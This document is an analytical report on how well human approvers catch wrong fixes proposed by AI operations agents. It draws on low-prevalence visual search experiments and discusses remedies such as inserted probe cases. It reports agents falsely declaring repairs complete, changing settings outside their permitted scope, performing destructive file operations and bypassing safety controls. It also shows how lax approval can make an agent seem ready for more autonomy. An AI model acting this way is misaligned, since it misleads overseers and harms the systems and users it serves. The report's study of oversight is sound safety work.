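The rows do not show that people approve a smaller share of bad cases when bad cases are more common. In Yan's experiment, the AI model raised the share of overreach among the requests from 39% to 70%, and people approved slightly more of it. The experiment does not test the low-prevalence effect, because the systems differed in other ways and the participants did not know the shares. People may also have judged the requests the model passed on differently because they knew it had looked at them first.

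The participants also never saw the long run of good work that is supposed to produce complacency. The programmers saw at most a few correct results before the next defect, and the volunteers judging requests saw six safe ones in total. An on-call engineer might see hundreds of sound fixes between two wrong ones. Both the low-prevalence effect and complacency should cause more misses under those conditions than in these experiments, though an engineer's greater skill and the cost of an outage might reduce them.

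## Estimating how many wrong fixes an on-call approver would let through

The low-prevalence effect matters to approvers only if the agent's wrong fixes are rare, and by most published measurements from 2025 and 2026 they aren't. The best agents in researchers' tests fail at a fifth or more of repairs, and companies that build or run such agents report error rates from under 5% to 18%.

### How often operations agents are wrong

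*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 20 repair tasks. Each task ran a realistic application under steady traffic, introduced one or more faults and gave the agent an hour to repair them. A repair passed only if the service recovered, the change survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. Overall, the agents failed 1,948 of 3,000 attempts (65%).

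An approver would have had to catch only some of those failures. In 317, the agent ran out of time or steps before announcing a repair. In 340, it made every change in the reference solution but stopped before the service recovered, and an approver could reasonably have accepted those changes. Another 448 were plainly wrong fixes, in which the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change, usually in a different part of the system from the fault.

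The agents' reports of success were unreliable. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts, but declared the repair complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 attempts passed.

These rates go out of date quickly. Averaged over each model's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37% of attempts and the newer GPT-6 Astra passed 59%. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% and Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

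They also depend on how hard the test is. *SREGym* (2026) poses one incident at a time, and the best agents diagnosed up to 72.6% of incidents and ended up to 78.5%, according to *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026). *SRE-Marathon* uses a much harsher test, with about sixty overlapping faults in an hour and a budget of under $8 per run. No agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they expired. Up to 35% of an agent's actions fell outside the part of the system that the incident had affected, though several agents took no such actions. With one of the two language models tested, four agents left users worse off than if nobody had acted, increasing degraded traffic by roughly a quarter to a half.

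A correct diagnosis can still lead to a wrong fix. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected 302 incidents from a demonstration shop and listed the valid repairs for each. The strongest language models named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when the methods that proposed repairs got both the service and the type of fault right, they chose an invalid repair 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. For example, an agent might correctly identify a failed network address lookup but then restart the service, which does not repair the lookup.

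Openly destructive actions seem to be rarer than failed repairs. Reviewers of 515 recorded attempts on *InfraBench* (2026), a test of infrastructure work, flagged three destructive file operations and two cases of bypassing a safety control. They may not have reviewed every action, so these counts are minimums.

Operators' own reports give lower error rates. The most informative is *KRCA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. From October 2025 to March 2026, the agent diagnosed 483 emergencies, and the engineers responsible for each service later established the true cause. The agent named both the right service and the right type of failure in 82% of cases. Most of its errors occurred when a service lacked the necessary monitoring or when several simultaneous failures hid the true cause.

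The other reports come from companies describing their own products. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says early customers of its DevOps Agent reported 94% accuracy in finding root causes, and it quotes a director at Audible who puts the figure at 84%. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, writes that agents repairing Microsoft's cloud network took unneeded action in fewer than 5% of cases and resolved over 90% of well-understood failures, but he gives no counts. AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, reports that engineers on one Microsoft product responded positively to 89% of an agent's root-cause results. That figure measures satisfaction, and an engineer can be satisfied with a diagnosis that later proves wrong.

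| Source | What counted as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, all agents | Repair failed a check | 65% |
| Fu and colleagues, best agent | Repair failed a check | 36% |
| Qi and colleagues | Invalid repair after a correct diagnosis | 40–62% |
| *SREGym*, best result | Incident not ended | 21.5% |
| *KRCA* | Wrong service or type of failure | 18% |
| AWS, Audible | Wrong root cause | 16% |
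| AWS, early customers | Wrong root cause | 6% |
| Malik | Action taken when none was needed | under 5% |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of cases, because Fu and colleagues designed their tasks to expose weaknesses in the best models, while a company's incidents include many familiar ones. The agent's design matters as much. In a test on past failures at Kuaishou, one language model named the right service 14% of the time when only prompted to reason step by step and 88% of the time inside the company's system. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared published designs on 90 cases, and the share of correct first answers ranged from 15.6% to 77.2%.

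The share of wrong fixes an approver sees will differ somewhat from each of these figures. Agents probably propose the right fix less often than they diagnose the incident correctly, as the results of Qi and colleagues suggest, although a restart can end an incident that the agent has misdiagnosed. An agent that passes unfamiliar incidents to a person, as Malik's does when its confidence is low, will show approvers fewer wrong fixes than its overall error rate implies.

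So probably between about 5% and 50% of the fixes an approver sees today are wrong, and the low-prevalence effect should be moderate at the lower end of that range. An error rate near 1% is plausible for a narrow class of routine fixes, or for future agents, but none of these sources reports one.

### From error rate to escaped fixes

The expected number of escaped wrong fixes is a product of three quantities:

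escaped wrong fixes = proposals × prevalence × miss rate

If approvers missed wrong fixes as often as the observers in the 2005 experiment missed tools, 1,000 proposals would give these results. The miss rates come from people searching pictures, so applying them to approvers is an inference.

| Prevalence | Wrong fixes proposed | Miss rate | Escaped | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 |
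| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The more reliable agent causes fewer escapes even though the approver catches a smaller share of its mistakes. But between the first row and the last, wrong proposals become 50 times rarer, while escapes become only about 12 times rarer.

A team could easily overlook that difference. Suppose it tests its approvers on proposals of which half are wrong, finds that they miss 7% of the wrong ones, and then deploys an agent that is wrong 1% of the time. Of 1,000 proposals, ten would be wrong, and the team would expect 0.7 of those to escape. With the correct miss rate of 30%, the formula gives 3. The team would also calculate a 48% chance that none escapes, but the correct figure is about 3%.

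The 2005 miss rates may be too low for approvers. In the experiment with an AI coding agent, programmers failed to fix 61% of silent defects, even though a third of their tasks contained one. At that rate, an approver would let through six of the ten wrong fixes in the last row. Even an approver who accepted everything would let through only ten, which limits the uncertainty.

As the agent improves, the approver also catches fewer wrong fixes per hour of reading. If each proposal takes five minutes to read, 1,000 take about 83 hours. At 50% prevalence the approver catches one wrong fix for every 11 minutes of reading, and at 1% one for every 12 hours. An approver could reasonably conclude that reading so carefully isn't worth the time, and reading less carefully would raise the miss rate.

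### When a better agent causes more escapes

Escapes per 1,000 proposals rise only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Suppose an approver misses 16 of the 100 wrong fixes in 1,000 proposals. If the agent improves to 50 wrong fixes per 1,000, the approver would have to miss more than 32% of them for escapes to rise. If it makes fewer than 16, escapes cannot exceed the original 16 even if the approver accepts everything.

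Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of how much checking is worth doing. The longer a worker looks at a piece of AI output, the more likely they are to find a mistake that is there. The worker chooses the checking time that minimises total cost, measured in minutes and including the cost of mistakes that get through. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

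average time to find a mistake / (cost of an escaped mistake − cost of repairing one that is found)

If a mistake takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with once it has escaped, the threshold error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. When the agent's error rate is above that, a worker who knows the true rate stops checking once the mistakes not yet found make up 0.85% of all items. A thousand proposals would then produce 8.5 escapes whether the agent was wrong 50% or 2% of the time. A better agent saves the worker time but doesn't reduce escapes until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when the worker stops checking altogether.

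In a variant, the worker stops as soon as they find one mistake, as an approver could. Escapes then rise from 6.0 to 8.4 per 1,000 as the agent's error rate falls from 30% to 2%.

Trusting the agent too much has a larger effect. Suppose an agent improves from 10% wrong to 5% wrong, and its approver comes to believe that it is wrong only 0.5% of the time. In the model, the approver then stops checking, and escapes go from 8.5 to 50 per 1,000. One-sided feedback could produce most of this tenfold underestimate, since the visible failure rate in the earlier calculation was between an eighth and a fifth of the true one.

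Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked the figures in short business briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it that the briefs were wrong only a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs.

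Total escapes can also rise because the team sends the agent more work. At 3 escapes per 1,000 proposals, a team would exceed its old total of 16 once it handled more than about 5,300 proposals in the time it used to handle 1,000. Agents are already used on a very large scale. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the company's agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents, with up to half resolved without a person.

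Fewer wrong fixes can do more damage if the actions are riskier. Sixteen pointless restarts that each prolong an outage by five minutes add 80 minutes in total, while three wrong database changes that each take two hours to undo take six hours. A team that trusts its approvers may allow such database changes because a person will look at them first. According to TechTarget, infrastructure vendors commonly answer worries about agents' reliability by having a person evaluate proposed solutions. In a demonstration Microsoft published, its agent ended an outage by opening a database server to public network access and adding a firewall rule, and the human contribution was "just approval clicks".

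Malik describes a more formal version of this, in which an agent first suggests actions, then acts with prior approval, and finally acts alone. One criterion for promotion is that people rarely override the agent. But approvers who miss wrong fixes also rarely override it, so the low-prevalence effect could make an agent look ready for more authority than it has earned. The other criteria, such as how often fixes succeed and how often the system reverses them, should catch fixes that visibly fail, but not a mistaken rollback that seems to work because a database lock happened to clear at the right moment.

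Some evidence suggests that people who are careful with an agent's work still approve its actions with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who did not. These are self-reports from volunteers about coding, where many actions are harmless, so they don't show how the same people would treat a change to a live system. But they cast doubt on whether adding an approval step makes a risky action safe.

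### When the evidence is weak

Approving almost everything can also be the best decision an approver can make. Suppose the approver sees a stated cause, a few log lines the agent chose and a proposed rollback, and wrong proposals look only slightly worse than sound ones. Assume d′ is therefore 1, half the value in the earlier table. If prevalence is 2% and both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 49 and the criterion c is ln(49)/1, or about 3.9. The ideal observer then approves more than 99.9% of wrong fixes and rejects almost no sound ones.

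| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Wrong fixes approved, of 20 | Sound fixes rejected, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 0 |
| 10 times | 17 | 18 |
| 49 times | 6 | 302 |

In the last row, the approver rejects 302 sound fixes to stop 14 wrong ones. Few teams would accept that for long during an outage. An approver who clicks "approve" within seconds may therefore be lazy, or may have correctly judged that nothing in the proposal could change the decision. Urging the second kind of approver to be more careful would mostly lead them to reject more sound fixes.

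When evidence is weak, the number of wrong fixes let through can also rise as the agent improves, even if the approver loses no skill or attention. At a d′ of 1 and equal costs, the ideal observer lets through about 154 wrong fixes in 1,000 proposals when half are wrong. When only 30% are wrong, it lets through about 191 because it approves much more readily. At 10%, the number falls to about 96. Today's agent error rates span this range of 10% to 50%.

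Gaps in the agent's evidence may be nearly useless as a warning sign. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Fu et al., 2026), a set of 754 diagnostic cases, reports a root-cause accuracy of 76% and complete supporting evidence in only 38%. If both figures cover the same cases, at least half of the correct diagnoses lacked complete evidence. Incomplete evidence is then at most twice as likely when a diagnosis is wrong as when it is right. At 2% prevalence, if approving a wrong fix is as bad as rejecting a right one, the approver would need a sign that is 49 times as likely when the diagnosis is wrong to justify rejecting the fix.

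The ideal observer in this calculation uses only the evidence it is given, whereas an approver can choose to open the log. Lijo's threshold can be adapted to that choice by counting minutes of outage instead of minutes of work. Suppose a flaw takes two minutes to find on average and a wrong fix prolongs the outage by an hour more than rejecting it would. Checking then reduces expected outage time only if more than about 3.3% of proposals are wrong, so at 2% the approver does better to approve at once. If a wrong fix prolongs the outage by ten hours more, the threshold falls to 0.33% and the approver should check. The rollback that stops every order at the online shop would be worth a two-minute check even if a very good agent proposed it, while a harmless restart might not be. Showing the time of the first failure beside the proposal would shorten the search and so lower the threshold for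 both.

### How approving differs from the laboratory task

All the escape counts above use either a miss rate from another task or a calculation, so the differences between the tasks matter. The directions in the last column are inferences from search experiments and the nature of on-call work, and nobody has measured them in approvers.

| | Search experiments | Approving fixes | Likely effect on the miss rate |
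|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Hundreds or thousands in a sitting | A few per shift | Lower |
| Time per case | Seconds | Minutes | Lower |
| Look of the target | A tool looks like a tool | A wrong fix can look identical to a sound one | Higher |
| Costs of the errors | Points or small payments | A longer outage either way | Depends on the action |
| Knowledge of the material | A few minutes' instruction | Often years with the system | Lower |

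Approvers who see only a few cases per shift have little chance to develop the fast, habitual "nothing wrong" response that caused many of the misses in easy search tasks. They are also less likely to be bored, though knowing that the agent is reliable may be enough to make them reluctant to call a fix wrong. Long gaps between cases also give them little practice in recognising wrong fixes.

An approver who reads for minutes should catch more wrong fixes than one who reads for seconds, but only if they spend the time on something that could expose the mistake. Rereading the agent's explanation adds almost no evidence. When experimenters slowed observers down, the observers still missed rare targets if the search was hard.

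The resemblance between wrong and sound fixes probably matters most, and it makes the wrong ones harder to catch. An approver who reads only the wording of the online shop's rollback can't tell the sound version from the wrong one (d′ = 0), because the two are worded the same. Paying more attention or expecting more errors won't help the approver distinguish them without checking something else, such as the time of the first failure. In the partial repairs that Fu and colleagues recorded, the agent had made some of the right changes, so the proposal would look sound to someone who checked each change but not whether any were missing.

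The miss rate could rise or fall when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Rejecting a sound fix does immediate harm, which favours approval, but approving a wrong one may waste only a few minutes or may destroy data. An approver who weighed these harms well would approve restarts freely and check anything irreversible carefully. Real approvers probably adjust poorly to such differences, so they are likely to treat the two kinds of action more alike than they should.

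Knowing the system should lower the miss rate by raising sensitivity. An engineer who remembers that the reporting job runs every night at about two has a reason to doubt the agent's explanation before opening any log. Fu and colleagues cite *DBA-Bench*, a test on live databases in which human administrators repaired 93.4% of problems safely and the best automated system 17.9%, so experts can know much that an agent does not. But those administrators were doing the repairs themselves, and an approver may never use the same knowledge once the agent has supplied a plausible answer.

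## Changing what reviewers expect to find and what a catch is worth

If people miss rare targets mainly because they have learned not to expect them, showing them more targets or giving them a stronger reason to find one should help. In experiments where people search pictures, researchers have added extra targets, told people they were missing more than they really were, appealed to their sense of duty, and offered rewards. Several of these methods lower the miss rate, but some do it by making people more willing to report a target, which also produces false alarms.

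### Bursts of common targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues published seven experiments on the problem, using simulated X-ray images of luggage. When weapons were rare, people missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in sensitivity. Most of the remedies failed. Making people wait before they could answer, for example, did not remove the effect. Two later papers differ on whether having two people search the same images reduced it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the methods that did not, while *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists it among those that did. Both could be right if a pair misses fewer weapons than one person does, but still misses more of them when they are rare.

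The remedy that worked was a high-prevalence burst. People searched a long run of bags in which weapons were rare, without learning whether their answers were right. Partway through, the researchers inserted a short block in which half of the bags held a weapon. After each answer in this block, the image stayed on the screen with any weapon circled in red and a message showing whether the person had found or missed it. The burst reduced misses in the ordinary bags, which still came without feedback. It used different guns and knives from the ordinary bags, so the improvement did not come from memorising particular weapons.

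In 2011, Wolfe told WBUR about a version for radiologists, a "booster shot" lasting several minutes before the day's reading. Half of the cases would contain a target, and the reader would get good feedback. He said it improved performance in the laboratory, but he did not yet know whether it would help in a clinic.

A burst is practical only if its effect lasts after it ends. In Wolfe's phone-app study of skin images, the effects of feedback carried over from one set to the next. *Just published*, a summary by Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, says that these effects can last for days and reappear when the person returns to a similar task. The data were collected over five days, so they can't show whether a burst would still help two weeks later.

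### Known targets mixed into the work

A burst takes people away from their real work for a while, so Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra targets could arrive one at a time. They had 102 students search displays of 12 letters for a T among Ls. Each student did one run of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another run with 50 extra displays added. For 52 students, the extra displays formed a burst in the middle of the run, and half contained a T. For the other 50 students, the extra displays were probe trials scattered at random through the run, and every one contained a T. Students got feedback only on the extra displays. It lasted three seconds and circled any T in red.

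Both kinds of extra display helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and scattering them worked about as well as grouping them. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. Students also took about 8% longer to answer that there was no T, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly. However, they had to judge a fifth more displays and spend time on feedback.

Two later experiments in the same paper measured the gain. People searched for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. One was the target in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%.

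| | Misses without probes | Misses with probes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 people, both targets | 32% | 24% |
| 81 people, often-probed target | 30% | 21% |
| 81 people, seldom-probed target | 33% | 30% |

In the smaller experiment, probes prevented about a quarter of the misses overall. In the larger one, they prevented a slightly larger share for the often-probed target, but the gain for the seldom-probed target was too small to distinguish from chance. People still missed at least a fifth of the targets.

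How closely the probes match the real targets therefore matters a great deal. In another experiment, with 160 students, Becker and colleagues varied the match from none to complete. The table gives the gain as an effect size, which is the average improvement in detection divided by how much that improvement varied between people. The middle column is calculated from the experiment's design. For comparison, each target appeared in 10% of displays without probes.

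| Share of probes with this target | Share of all displays with this target | Gain from probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | None |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Probes did not improve detection of a target that never appeared in them. They made that target slightly rarer, because they added displays that did not contain it. This fits Becker and colleagues' favoured explanation, that people track how common each particular target is and probes make some targets seem more common than they are. Because the unprobed target became rarer, the experiment cannot show what would happen if its share of all cases stayed the same.

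The experiment with 32 people tracked their eyes. With probes, people never looked at 12.5% of the targets, compared with 17.8% without them, and that difference accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction in misses. With probes, they also looked first at letters that resembled the often-probed target, but they did not look at more letters before giving up and were not significantly better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. So the probes in this experiment mostly changed where people looked first. The longer searches in the other experiments suggest that probes can also make people give up later, though that did not help them find the unprobed target.

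Probes helped even without feedback. In the experiment with 81 people, 38 got no feedback on the probes, so the probes looked exactly like ordinary displays to them. They still found more of the often-probed targets than they did without probes, and their gain was not significantly different from that of the group with feedback. The group with feedback was more accurate overall, but that figure includes the run without probes, in which nobody got feedback. People in that group may have been better searchers, or some of them may have carried over what they learned from an earlier run with probes.

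Becker and colleagues also suggest that feedback helps people find seldom-probed targets, because only the group with feedback improved on them. The evidence is thin, since the reported p-value of 0.042 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. They still recommend feedback, partly because people who aren't told they missed a probe have no reason to think that targets are common. Without feedback, people missed about 30% of the probes.

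Telling people that targets are common would be a simpler way to raise perceived prevalence, but it may not change how they search. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations people form from experience affect search differently from those they get from instructions. Reed and colleagues told radiologists to expect more or fewer abnormal X-rays and found no measurable difference in how they read them.

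Becker and colleagues argue that probes improve sensitivity, since misses fell and false alarms did not rise. They may be right, but false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or c. Suppose the false alarm rate in the larger experiment was 1%, and probes only made people more willing to report a target. Cutting misses from 31% to 26% would then raise the false alarm rate to about 1.5%, or less than one extra false alarm per person in 120 empty displays. A harder task would separate the two explanations more clearly. The researchers also measured the gain only while probes continued, so it's unclear how long it would last without them.

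### Threat images in real luggage

Airports already use a form of probe trial called threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts images of weapons or explosives into real X-rays of bags. A screener who reports one learns immediately that it was projected. Many countries require TIP, according to Becker and colleagues, but mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

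Some evidence suggests that TIP also works as a treatment. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues showing that threat detection improved in airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that had not. Screeners also said TIP made the job more engaging, which may have kept them more alert.

A comparison between airports is weaker evidence than an experiment because, unless airports were chosen at random to get the system first, they may have differed in staffing, training or equipment. Finding more of the weapons that inspectors carry through as a test would be a real gain, but finding more projected images could mean only that screeners had learned what those images look like. US performance data are classified as sensitive, so it is hard for outsiders to find out how often images should appear or what the library should contain.

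The experiments with letters suggest that both choices matter. A probe library of guns and knives might do little to help people find explosives, and Becker and colleagues doubt that frequent probes could cover the full range of real threats. They think varied examples might prepare people for weapons as a category, but their experiments did not test this.

If the software put a threat into one bag in 50, screeners would work at a prevalence of about 2%, at which people in laboratory experiments missed roughly 30% to 40% of targets. Raising prevalence to 10% or 50% would take far more projected threats, which would slow screening because each reported threat takes time to clear. Wolfe told WBUR that planting more weapons would make a queue that reaches halfway into the terminal go all the way in. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not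 improve sensitivity over the alternative of using a second reader.

### Telling people they are missing more than they are

Another way to make targets seem common is to give people false feedback. Kunar and colleagues describe a 2012 letter search in which Schwark and colleagues told people, after 20% of the displays without a target, that they had missed one. People then missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. They also earned and lost points for their answers, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the false feedback.

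Kunar and colleagues removed the points. They gave 60 people without medical training 500 mammograms each, 20 of which (4%) contained a cancer. One group of 20 got no feedback. Another read four times during the session that most people missed 20% of cancers and that their own group was missing about 40%. The third group read that it was missing about 16.5%. The researchers had chosen these numbers in advance, regardless of how anyone performed.

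People who read that they were doing badly missed far fewer cancers than people who got no feedback. The effect size was 1.63, so the average person in the criticized group missed fewer cancers than roughly 95% of the people without feedback. The criticized group also raised many more false alarms, with an effect size of 1.29. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but they became much more willing to report a cancer and took longer to decide that there was none. Praise had no measurable effect on either kind of error.

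A second experiment tested whether telling people that they were making too many errors of both kinds would reduce misses without increasing false alarms. False alarms still rose compared with a group that got no feedback, and misses no longer fell significantly. Kunar and colleagues do not explain why people raised more false alarms after being told they were raising too many. Perhaps the miss rate in the feedback stood out because it was larger, at about 40% compared with about 16.5% for false alarms.

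How many more sound fixes an approver rejects after a shift in criterion depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose an approver becomes readier to reject, so that the miss rate for wrong fixes falls from 30% to 20%, while d′ stays the same. If ten of 1,000 proposals are wrong, the approver catches one more wrong fix. The table shows how many of the 990 sound fixes the approver rejects before and after the change.

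| d′ | Sound fixes rejected at 30% misses | Sound fixes rejected at 20% misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | 433 |
| 2 | 69 | 122 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 |

At a d′ of 2, the approver rejects 53 more sound fixes to stop one more wrong one. If each rejection prolongs an outage by 15 minutes, together they add about 13 hours, so the change is worth making only if the wrong fix would have done more harm than that. At a d′ of 3, stopping one more wrong fix adds about two hours. The same tradeoff applies to any remedy that works by shifting the criterion, including a burst, so it is better to improve what the approver can see first.

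Deceiving staff causes other problems. Kunar and colleagues used error rates that people would find plausible, and note that people might not believe feedback two or three times worse than their real performance. They did not ask whether participants doubted the feedback they got. An employee who hears the same false figure every month has a much better chance of finding out than a student in a single session, and may then stop believing true figures as well. In the first experiment, the people told they were doing badly also rated their own effort and motivation lowest, which would be a worrying side effect in a job that people do for years.

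### Pledges, importance and rewards

Appeals to conscience cost less and are more honest. Kunar and colleagues had 20 people read that searching for rare targets has important consequences, then sign a pledge to search as well as they could. In a letter search with a T in 4% of displays, they missed fewer Ts than 20 people who had signed nothing (effect size 0.79). The pledge group also had higher sensitivity, and the two groups' false alarms did not differ significantly. In the mammogram task, the pledge had no significant effect on any measure.

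They suspected that people looking for cancer were already trying hard, and tested this by giving two further groups different introductions to the mammograms. One described breast screening in neutral terms. The other explained the harm caused by wrong diagnoses and told people the research might help save lives. People who read the second version missed fewer cancers (effect size 0.87), with no significant difference in false alarms.

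It is unclear exactly what changed. There was weak evidence that the second group's criterion was less conservative, but a pure shift in criterion should have raised false alarms, and they did not rise detectably. Sensitivity may also have improved slightly, which an experiment with 20 people per group could easily fail to detect. Feeling motivated does not seem to be enough to reduce misses. In the experiment with false feedback, people who read that they were doing well reported the most motivation but missed as many cancers as those who got no feedback. Becker and colleagues mention another experiment in which filming people as they searched improved detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

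Professionals may gain less from such a message. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues knew that their clinic cases were real patients, and still missed more cancers there than in a laboratory. An engineer seldom needs a reminder during an outage that outages matter. A reminder that wrong fixes do harm might be more useful, because the pressure during an incident is mostly to act quickly.

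Rewards directly increase the value of a catch. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) tested the effect of rewards online. Participants looked for three household objects, such as a kettle or a helmet, in displays of eight objects. Half of the displays contained one of the three. One appeared in 35% of all displays, another in 10% and the third in 5%. Correct answers given within a second earned points, and each point was an entry in a lottery for three prizes of £25.

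In one experiment, people earned seven points for finding the rarest object, two for the next rarest and one for the most common. In another, with different people, every object earned two points. People missed the rarest object most often in both experiments, but the gap in misses between the rarest and most common objects was smaller when the rarest earned more points. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the evidence for the difference in misses was modest (p = 0.019), so it needs repeating.

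The points would have removed the effect if people had weighed payoff and rarity equally, because multiplying each object's share of the target displays by its points gives 0.7 for both the rarest and the most common object. But people still favoured the most common one. This agrees with the earlier finding that people adjust less well to unequal payoffs than to rarity.

Other results on rewards conflict. Navalpakkam and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers and penalising misses reduced the effect in a search for a line at a particular angle, but Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite two later studies that contradict this. Rewards also need to account for both kinds of error, because a bonus only for catches would encourage false alarms. In these experiments, people also earned points for correctly answering that there was no target, which discouraged them from reporting one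 every time.

### What on-call teams would have to do

The participants in these experiments searched for letters, household objects, weapons and tumours. None of them had to decide whether to approve a fix, so everything that follows is an inference from their results, and a team should treat it as untested.

False feedback looks unsuitable for approvers. They can usually see whether an approved fix worked and can read the record of past incidents, so they could check a claim that they were letting 40% of wrong fixes through. The feedback would also have to be repeated, and the experiments give no reason to expect fewer misses without more rejections of sound fixes. A team that inserted proposals it knew were wrong could instead tell approvers their real miss rate on them. A true message such as "you approved three of the last ten wrong proposals" is much the same kind of message as the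 one participants read, which said they were missing 40% of cancers.

If an approver reviews ten proposals a week and one in a hundred is wrong, a reward for rejecting wrong fixes would pay out only about five times a year, even if the approver caught every one. The team would also have to decide whether each rejected fix had really been wrong, which often takes a long investigation. Rewarding catches on inserted cases would solve both problems, because these cases come up often and the team already knows the right answer.

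If a team added one wrong proposal for every five real ones, the ratio in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, an approver with ten real proposals a week would see two more. About one proposal in six would then be wrong, instead of one in a hundred. At five minutes each, the extra proposals would take under nine hours a year to read. A burst of 50 cases, the size used in the same study, would take more than four hours at that pace. A team could run a shorter burst at the start of each on-call week, with perhaps ten recorded incidents, half of them with wrong proposals. This would take less than an hour, but Becker and colleagues did not test so small a burst.

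The effect of a burst may also fade faster in on-call work. In the 2007 experiments, people got no feedback after the burst, so they had no sign that targets were rare again. An approver does get that sign, because one approved fix after another succeeds. This is a reason to insert cases continually rather than in a monthly burst.

Inserting them into live incidents carries a risk that letter displays do not, because customers wait during a real outage while the approver reads a false proposal. An approver who rejects it may start a diagnosis alone before learning that it was planted. The software would have to prevent the planted change from running and, as soon as the approver answered, disclose that it was planted and show the agent's real proposal. Replaying recorded incidents in quiet hours avoids these dangers, but approvers would know it was an exercise and might check more carefully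 than they do in a real outage. Either way, approvers should know in advance that the team inserts cases, as the radiologists in the Boston clinic did.

Inserted cases would also let a team measure an approver's miss rate, which it can't learn from its incident records. At two a week, an approver would judge about 100 known wrong proposals in a year. Someone who approved 30 of them would have a miss rate between about 21% and 40%. The rate for real cases would be the same only if they were as hard to spot as the inserted ones.

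The hardest requirement is that planted wrong fixes resemble real ones. In the letter experiments, people got no better at finding a target that the probes never showed. A team that planted only rollbacks to the wrong release should therefore expect better checking of rollbacks, and perhaps no improvement on other mistakes. The tests of operations agents suggest that the set should also include restarts that leave the underlying fault in place, changes to a part of the system unrelated to the fault, and cases where the agent fixes one of two problems and declares the incident over. With ten kinds of mistake in equal numbers, each would make up 10% of the planted cases, half the smallest share that produced a gain in the letter experiments.

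The kinds of planted cases might not need to be so narrow. Probes in letter searches seem to work by drawing the eye to certain shapes, but reviewers find a wrong fix by making the check that would expose it. Comparing the time of the first failure with the time of the suspected cause would expose the bad rollback at the online shop, and also a proposal that blamed a configuration change made after the trouble began. So it may be better to sort planted cases by the evidence that reveals the mistake than by the action the agent proposes, and to make sure each kind of check comes up often.

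That means feedback has to teach approvers where to look, as well as that wrong fixes exist. Everyone in the letter experiments already knew what a T looks like, which may be why feedback added so little. An approver who accepts the planted rollback may not know what they should have looked at. The equivalent of the red circle would be the log line from 02:06, shown beside the time of the release.

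The team would need to replace the set regularly, because each new version of an agent may make different mistakes. Cases built from last year's errors could train approvers to catch mistakes the agent no longer makes, while the new ones became a smaller share of what they see. The best source is probably the team's own recent proposals that were rejected, or that were approved and turned out to be wrong, once someone has established the true cause. An agent that is seldom wrong supplies few of those, so the team would have to write some cases itself, for example by taking a sound proposal from an old incident and changing the facts in the log until the proposal no longer fits.

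## Changing the review procedure and adding a second reviewer

A team can also keep the same mix of cases and change how people review them. Searchers may stop too soon when targets are rare, so researchers have tried several procedures meant to make them look at more of the image, but most have failed.

In one study, an eye tracker showed people, while they were still searching, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people did not search more thoroughly, and the low-prevalence effect stayed the same size. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split the items into two halves, separated in space or time, so that people had less to search at once, but this did not counteract the effect either. Filming people, making them wait, and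 letting them correct their last answer also left the effect in place, except in some easy searches.

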